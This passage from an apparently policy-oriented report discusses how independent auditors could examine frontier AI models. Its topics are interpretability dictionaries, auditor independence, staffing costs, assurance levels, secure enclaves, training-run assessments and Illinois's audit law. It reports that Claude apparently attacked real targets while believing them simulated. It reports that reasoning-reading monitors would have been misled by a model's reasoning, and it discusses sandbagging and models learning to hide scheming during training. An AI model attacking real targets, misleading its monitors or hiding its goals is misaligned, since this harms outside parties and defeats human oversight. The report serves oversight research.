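Outside researchers already rely on dictionaries from developers, such as Google's Gemma Scope. Borrowing one is merely convenient for an auditor that could afford to train its own, but if only the developer can afford to train one, as may be true of a large cross-layer transcoder, the developer's choices of training text and labels limit what the auditor can find.

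The auditor can test a supplied dictionary by planting hidden flaws in copies of the model through training, keeping them secret from the developer, and seeing whether analysts using the dictionary can find them. If the analysts found all ten planted flaws, the auditor could be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than about 26% of similar ones. Finding all 30 of 30 would lower that limit to about 10%. Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true miss rate could be higher.

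A dictionary's success can depend on whether its training text happened to cover the flaw, as in Anthropic's auditing game, so a failed test would not prove bad faith. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most features in large transcoders change with the random starting numbers, so differences from a second dictionary would prove little either. Labels are easier to check, because having an AI model describe 1,000 randomly chosen features again would cost about $20, at 2 cents each.

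Free credits for questioning a model are mainly a convenience, because an institute can buy 1,000 agent runs for around $1,000. Free credits for larger computing jobs can affect an institute's independence. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per transcript and $5 per million tokens, the review would cost $460,000. AISI could afford to repeat it, but doing so would take nearly 5% of the US centre's annual budget.

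Repeating 1% of the review would cost only $4,600 but would be a poor check, because the four known incidents involved seven runs and a random 1% sample would have about a 7% chance of including any of them. A better test would be to hide invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the developer's search finds.

### Claude as the auditor of Claude

An auditing agent built on the developer's own model may share the blind spots of the model it audits. Anthropic's experience with automated monitors suggests that the audited model's reasoning could also mislead the agent. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents in its own tests. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody would be harmed.

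This form of dependence threatens an auditor's independence, but it is among the cheapest to reduce. The auditor could repeat important steps with a rival's model, though changing the supplier alone would not be enough, because the same argument might sway both models. The auditor could also have one agent assess only the audited model's actions and another assess its reasoning as well, with a person reviewing cases where the two reached different conclusions.

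### Former colleagues and funding

AISI recruits from the companies it tests. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may also trust old colleagues too much or hope to return to industry. That threatens an audit's independence even when everyone acts in good faith. An institute can require staff to sell their shares, as AISI's chair did, and keep them off audits of a recent employer. But excluding two people from a team of five would leave only three, so the institute might have to let them answer technical questions but not judge the results.

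Financial dependence on developers is less of a concern for public bodies, because developers don't set their budgets. It is more of a concern for private evaluators and for free tools such as circuit-tracer, which Anthropic's fellowship programme supported. Disclosing such funding and having someone unconnected to the developer repeat the main results are reasonable checks.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An auditor that needs Anthropic's permission, servers and feature dictionary would struggle to meet the operational part of that standard, even if it were financially independent.

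### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to control access, above all the risk of theft, which rises with each extra copy of a model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes and fit on an ordinary disk drive.

Outside testers have had security problems. Attackers stole a key from METR in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credits for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses and has increased its spending on security. In AISI's July incident, the danger came from the agents it was testing, but that incident would also make a developer more cautious.

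The developers' own record weakens this argument. Anthropic's four incidents also happened because of a faulty test environment, in evaluations an outside partner built for it. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Weak security at the developers is a reason not to make more copies of the weights, but it doesn't justify keeping auditors off the developers' servers, where they could work without taking the weights away.

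Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Trade secrets are harder to protect once an auditor has seen them, since an auditor who learned how one company trains its models might later work for a rival.

METR's reviews show that a developer can keep a passage from the public and still let an evaluator read it, but readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only certain people inside METR may see.

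Third, the developers argue that they know their own systems best. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts, examine its training environments and compare successive versions of Claude, and no outsider has had the material to do the same. Even so, its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In July it said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

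Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude had internet access. Its staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered the fourth incident in it.

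## Proposals for organising and paying for independent audits

Aircraft makers and nuclear plants have to accept inspection, while AI developers can mostly still decide whether to be audited. Several proposals would move AI towards similar requirements, but they differ on whether governments should examine models themselves or supervise private auditors. The most detailed proposal leaves white-box access until a later stage. Illinois, the first US state to require annual audits, doesn't appear to require anyone to examine a model's internals.

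### Audits in nine other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares how regulators and private firms audit civil aircraft, medical software, company accounts, securities ratings, radio devices, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The case study of online platforms is European, and the rest are American. The paper rates each industry on seven factors, including how much harm a failure could do to outsiders, how hard the product is to check and how sensitive the information is. The ratings are based on rough proxies, such as the number of Google News results to measure public concern and typical salaries to measure how rare the skills are.

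*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), a longer version of the paper, averages the ratings on a scale from 1 to 3. Company accounts and radio devices scored lowest, at 1.43, and nuclear cybersecurity scored highest, at 2.66. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were serious and a few large companies dominated the market, while private firms did most of it where there were many products to check and a mistake would do less harm.

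AI's average was between 1.7 and 2.86, because people disagree about how dangerous it is. The lower figure would put AI below power-grid cybersecurity (1.86) and the higher one above nuclear cybersecurity. The comparison can therefore help a government organise audits only once the government has decided for itself how dangerous AI is.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in white-box and grey-box evaluations of critical risks, such as threats to national security. These evaluations involve sensitive information and have no standard method, so a private auditor chosen by the developer would be hard to supervise. Private firms could handle governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmark tests under public oversight. For the difficult evaluations, they suggest a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer.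 The developer's staff would contribute knowledge that outsiders lack, but including them would restore some of the dependence on developers that public auditing is meant to avoid.

Brundage and colleagues would give most of the audit work to private organisations, because they doubt that governments can hire enough specialists. As a compromise, a government could choose and pay outside experts, as the European Commission may do under its 2026 regulation. Stein and colleagues expect such experts to be more independent than auditors the developer chooses, but slower to hire because of public tendering. A list of accredited experts with contracts agreed in advance would save time.

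The study describes how industries divide the work of auditing and assumes that a division suited to the risks will be effective. It didn't measure how many problems the auditors found, so it doesn't show that audits work better when governments carry them out.

### Who pays the inspector

A compulsory fee can protect the independence of a body that supervises auditors without making the auditors themselves independent, as in US financial auditing. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Listed companies help fund the board through a compulsory fee, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems, including "rubber stamping" before the 2008 financial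 crisis.

Stein and colleagues cite a field experiment with pollution auditors in India as evidence that independence affects audit quality. In the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

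Delegation lets a regulator employ fewer staff but makes it rely on the people it is supposed to check. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets approved individuals and organisations, including aircraft makers' own employees, carry out some inspections on its behalf. Congress tightened the rules on delegation after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Even with delegation, the agency has about 1,800 people in audit-related work. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* estimates that about 226 of them oversee delegates and approved manufacturers, though this assumes that one division splits its staff evenly among its tasks.

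By the same kind of estimate, about eight federal employees oversee the system for checking radio devices, in which private bodies do most of the checks. Delegation is easier to justify here than in aviation because the tests are standard and the devices do relatively little harm. Interpretability has no standard test that a delegate could run and a regulator could quickly recheck, so delegating audits to a developer would carry more of the risks of delegation in aviation.

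### How many staff a public auditor would need

Stein and colleagues estimate how many staff AI audits would need by scaling other regulators' staff numbers to the size of the US AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Industry | Public staff in audit-related work | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
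| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Company accounts, radio devices, securities ratings | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 each |

They conclude that a country like the US would need hundreds of people if AI proves as critical as the industries at the top of the table. AISI has just over 100 technical staff, and the US centre's $10 million budget would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

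The nuclear figure is the weakest because it scales up a few dozen staff from a market of only about $540 million to the size of the AI industry. The method also ties staff to revenue, so at aviation's ratio of 29 staff per billion dollars, a $100 billion AI industry would need 2,900 auditors even if it still had the same few developers. The researchers acknowledge that the industry's size may not match the demand for audits.

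Their second method adds up the tasks in auditing a single model. For tests that need white-box access, such as tests for deception or the ability to replicate without human help, they estimate 10 to 100 people for a month. At the UK public rates assumed earlier, that would cost between $190,000 and $1.9 million. Even the low end is nearly six times the 240 hours AISI's auditors spent on five models in the sandbagging game, and those auditors misjudged most of the models. These estimates date from early 2024, when AI agents could do much less of the work.

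### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they assume that the company may be deceiving them.

The costs in the table are the researchers' own very uncertain estimates. The last column converts them into staff numbers, assuming the whole budget is spent on staff at $550,000 per person per year. This is the lower industry rate used earlier and includes overheads.

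| Level | Length | Access to the model | Auditors | Cost | Equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Black-box, with several versions and the written reasoning | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | 6 to 13 person-months |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, including next-token probabilities | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more | Nearly 2 person-years or more |
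| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several accredited auditors | Several million dollars a year | 5 to 9 people, at $3 million to $5 million |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | White-box, plus training data and checks on the hardware | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | As for AAL-3 |

Auditors also learn more about the developer at each higher level. At AAL-1 they read selected documents and interview a few key people. At AAL-2 they repeat some of the developer's own tests and compare its policies with what its staff do. At AAL-3 they may examine any system or decision, and they follow major training runs as they happen.

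Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither normally includes access to activations, so a government that followed this advice would not get an interpretability audit. In January 2026 the researchers thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if large investments began soon, and AAL-4 in late 2027.

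Some interpretability tests should be allowed before AAL-3. That level costs millions because it covers the whole company for years, while a probe that checks one claim about one model needs less than a dollar of chip time. An AAL-2 auditor could add such a test if the developer agreed. This would be consistent with Brundage and colleagues' view that access should depend on the particular audit.

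The AAL-3 budget also looks low. For six developers, it would pay for roughly 30 to 55 people in total, while Stein and colleagues expect a public body to need hundreds. Training and labelling a single cross-layer transcoder (CLT) at 7% efficiency would cost $8.2 million, more than a year of AAL-3 at the prices in the table. The two staffing figures are estimates of different things, but they are so far apart that a government shouldn't base a budget on either alone.

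The proposal has strict rules on independence. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, payment should not depend on the findings, and people who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on their former employer. Audit firms should also avoid relying on one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which would be hard to meet in AI because an auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could take on other work.

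They also want a body like the PCAOB to accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could pay more than a government department, which would help it hire specialists. Auditors may also need some protection from lawsuits, because a small firm could otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest models for fear that the developer would sue over an unfavourable report.

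### Working on weights that stay with the developer

Deeper access would be easier to negotiate if an auditor could study a model without being able to steal it. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer visits to the developer's site but consider them unfeasible as a general system, because governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies and AI has no international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. These objections are weaker for inspectors from the developer's own country. For remote audits, the paper describes tools that developers and auditors could combine in different ways.

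The developer keeps the weights and gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of them, so the auditor can check that nobody has substituted a safer model. The auditor then sends in code, which can run through an interface that allows only agreed kinds of request, or inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. An enclave can prevent the auditor from copying the weights and the developer from seeing the tests.

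Only the results leave the site. The developer can limit the connection speed so that stealing a large file would be slow and easy to notice. The auditor can add random noise to published statistics to avoid revealing individual training examples. A tamper-proof log records who ran what, in case of a later dispute. It would be better for an independent party to keep this log, because a developer who could read it would learn what the auditor was looking for.

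A speed limit would largely determine where the auditor trains a dictionary. The activations for the single-layer sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the earlier example take up more than 20 times as much space as the weights of a trillion-parameter model, so a connection slow enough to protect the weights would be far too slow to export the activations. The auditor would have to train the SAE at the developer's site and take away only the trained SAE, which would fill about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The CLT would fill nearly 14 terabytes, several times as much as the model itself, so it would probably have to stay at the site.

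The software for this is still at an early stage. In 2025 it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, and Tlaie and Farrell judged computing on encrypted data far from usable for modern language models. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tested software from OpenMined, a non-profit, that runs evaluations inside enclaves on H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. An interpretability audit would be a harder test because it needs many chips at once and code that changes as the auditor learns more.

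Technical barriers also can't stop people from being careless. Several of the threats that Tlaie and Farrell list involve stolen or exposed login details, and METR has since lost a key this way. Tlaie and Farrell recommend staff training and confidentiality agreements that carry clear penalties but don't stop whistleblowers from reporting problems.

### Assessing the training run

Even full access to a finished model may come too late to find some problems. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model could learn to scheme during training, meaning to secretly pursue its own goals, and become better at hiding this before release. Its author thinks it more likely than not that scheming would be detectable at some point in training but much harder to detect in the final model. This is a personal judgement, and nobody has yet observed a model that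 schemes consistently.

A training-run assessment would cover the later stages of training, after the model has learned from a large body of text. Apollo describes three kinds of access. In checkpoint tests, the assessor tests copies of the model saved partway through training, or the developer runs the assessor's tests and returns the answers. Data inspections cover the training examples, the tasks, the reward signals and the model's attempts at the tasks. In a process review, the developer shows what it changed whenever it saw something worrying. Without that record, an assessor couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed a fault or just trained the model to stop mentioning it.

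Apollo distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and secrets that can be described in a few sentences, such as a new training method. Slow connections protect the first kind, but only confidentiality agreements protect the second, because an assessor can't forget what they have read. The post suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer could also run the assessor's questions over the data and return only scores, though the assessor would probably need to see some raw examples to improve the questions.

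The post gives no price but predicts that assessments will not delay releases, since they can take place while training continues. At the rates assumed earlier for reviewing transcripts, having an AI model read a million training attempts would cost about $50,000. Inspecting data also worked well in Anthropic's hidden-objective game.

These assessments would mostly cover training records and the model's written reasoning, so they would not replace an interpretability audit. If written reasoning becomes less informative, assessors may want to examine each checkpoint's internals too. Probes would add little to the cost, but training a new dictionary for every checkpoint could add a lot.

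Apollo is itself an evaluator and intends to carry out such assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. It also argued for more access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), and in the autumn it proposed "embedded" evaluators with lasting access to a developer. But in the July post, Apollo concedes that developers know their own training better than any outsider could, and it doubts that assessments would save them much money by finding ordinary faults.

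### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the state's House of Representatives 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

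The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which requires it to write and follow a safety framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer then publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials receive only the redacted version, they may not see the evidence behind a disputed finding.

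The developer hires the auditor and so presumably pays for the audit, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues warn about. The state may also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, but these fees don't pay for the audits.

Neither Levi and colleagues nor LegiScan mentions a duty to examine a model's internals. An auditor might need activations if a developer's framework relied on an interpretability test, but would otherwise have little reason to ask for them. The law could therefore expose a developer that uses interpretability to closer checks than one that doesn't, which might discourage some companies from promising to use it.

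Fines may not be enough to enforce the duty to get an audit. A developer that fails to get one can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, so a developer wouldn't save much by skipping it. But a fine of that size matters little to a company with billions in revenue, and bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

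According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations, including after release, at least where they can find qualified evaluators. There are few evaluators, so this exception could matter a lot. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed.

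Brundage and colleagues mention no requirement in the code for those evaluators to study a model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell urged that future versions explicitly endorse access that goes deeper than black-box. For now, the Commission's power to demand white-box access gives interpretability audits in Europe a clearer legal basis than the code does.

### Ways to meet the cost

A compulsory levy on developers would best protect auditors' independence, because a developer couldn't withhold payment after a bad report. With the public-sector team assumed earlier, auditing one model with SAEs and natural language autoencoders would cost about $1.3 million. Using a CLT instead would raise this to between $2.9 million and $9.3 million, depending on how efficiently the chips ran. For a developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, the cheapest audit would cost 0.26% of revenue and the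 most expensive 1.9%.

The main objection to a levy is that it would be slow to introduce, because it needs legislation. Developers would also have a reason to lobby over the rate every year, and a government could cut the auditor's budget for its own reasons, so the law would have to protect the money from both. The administration fees in Illinois show that a state can charge developers for oversight, and lawmakers could do the same for audits.

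Public computing is quicker to use where it already exists, as in the UK, and doesn't depend on the developer. It would save little on most audits, though, because chips and labels make up only about a tenth of the $1.3 million audit and the rest pays for people's time. It would help more with a CLT, but the developer would first have to let its model's activations leave its servers.

Developers could instead build the dictionaries and let auditors check them. This would save the public $1.8 million to $8.2 million per CLT, and could be very fast if the developer already had one. It is the least independent option, since the developer would choose the training text and the labels. Planted flaws and a second set of labels, described earlier, would catch some problems but not every gap. A law that required dictionaries could force companies to keep building a tool that researchers have started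 to doubt. It would be safer to require developers to share whatever interpretability tools they already use to support a safety claim.

Government institutes could also pool their resources. Ten institutes could split the $1.8 million cost of an efficient CLT, paying $180,000 each. Sharing staff might help more. If each institute paid about $230,000 a year for one specialist, together they would have the ten-person team assumed earlier. The institutes have some experience of working together. Brundage and colleagues report that nine governments and the European Commission formed a network in 2024, and that several members announced a joint test of AI agents in 2025.

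Pooling would make it harder for a developer to pressure a single institute, but it requires the developer, and sometimes its home government, to let foreigners see the results. The US intervention in September 2026 showed how easily that permission can be lost. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. Institutes could begin with shared software and open-weight models, which need no such permission, while they negotiate access to closed models.

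Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay too, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But some insurers have begun to exclude harms caused by AI, and an insurer has little reason to investigate damage it doesn't cover. The researchers find too little evidence to recommend any single way of paying, and call for urgent research on the alternatives.

A government could use a levy to pay the auditor's staff and have the developer supply the chips at its own site, since the model's activations would probably have to stay there anyway. The auditor would then have no reason to economise on chips it didn't pay for, and the developer might object that a large training job was unnecessary. The law could give auditors a fixed allowance of computing each year and let an independent referee decide on requests for more.
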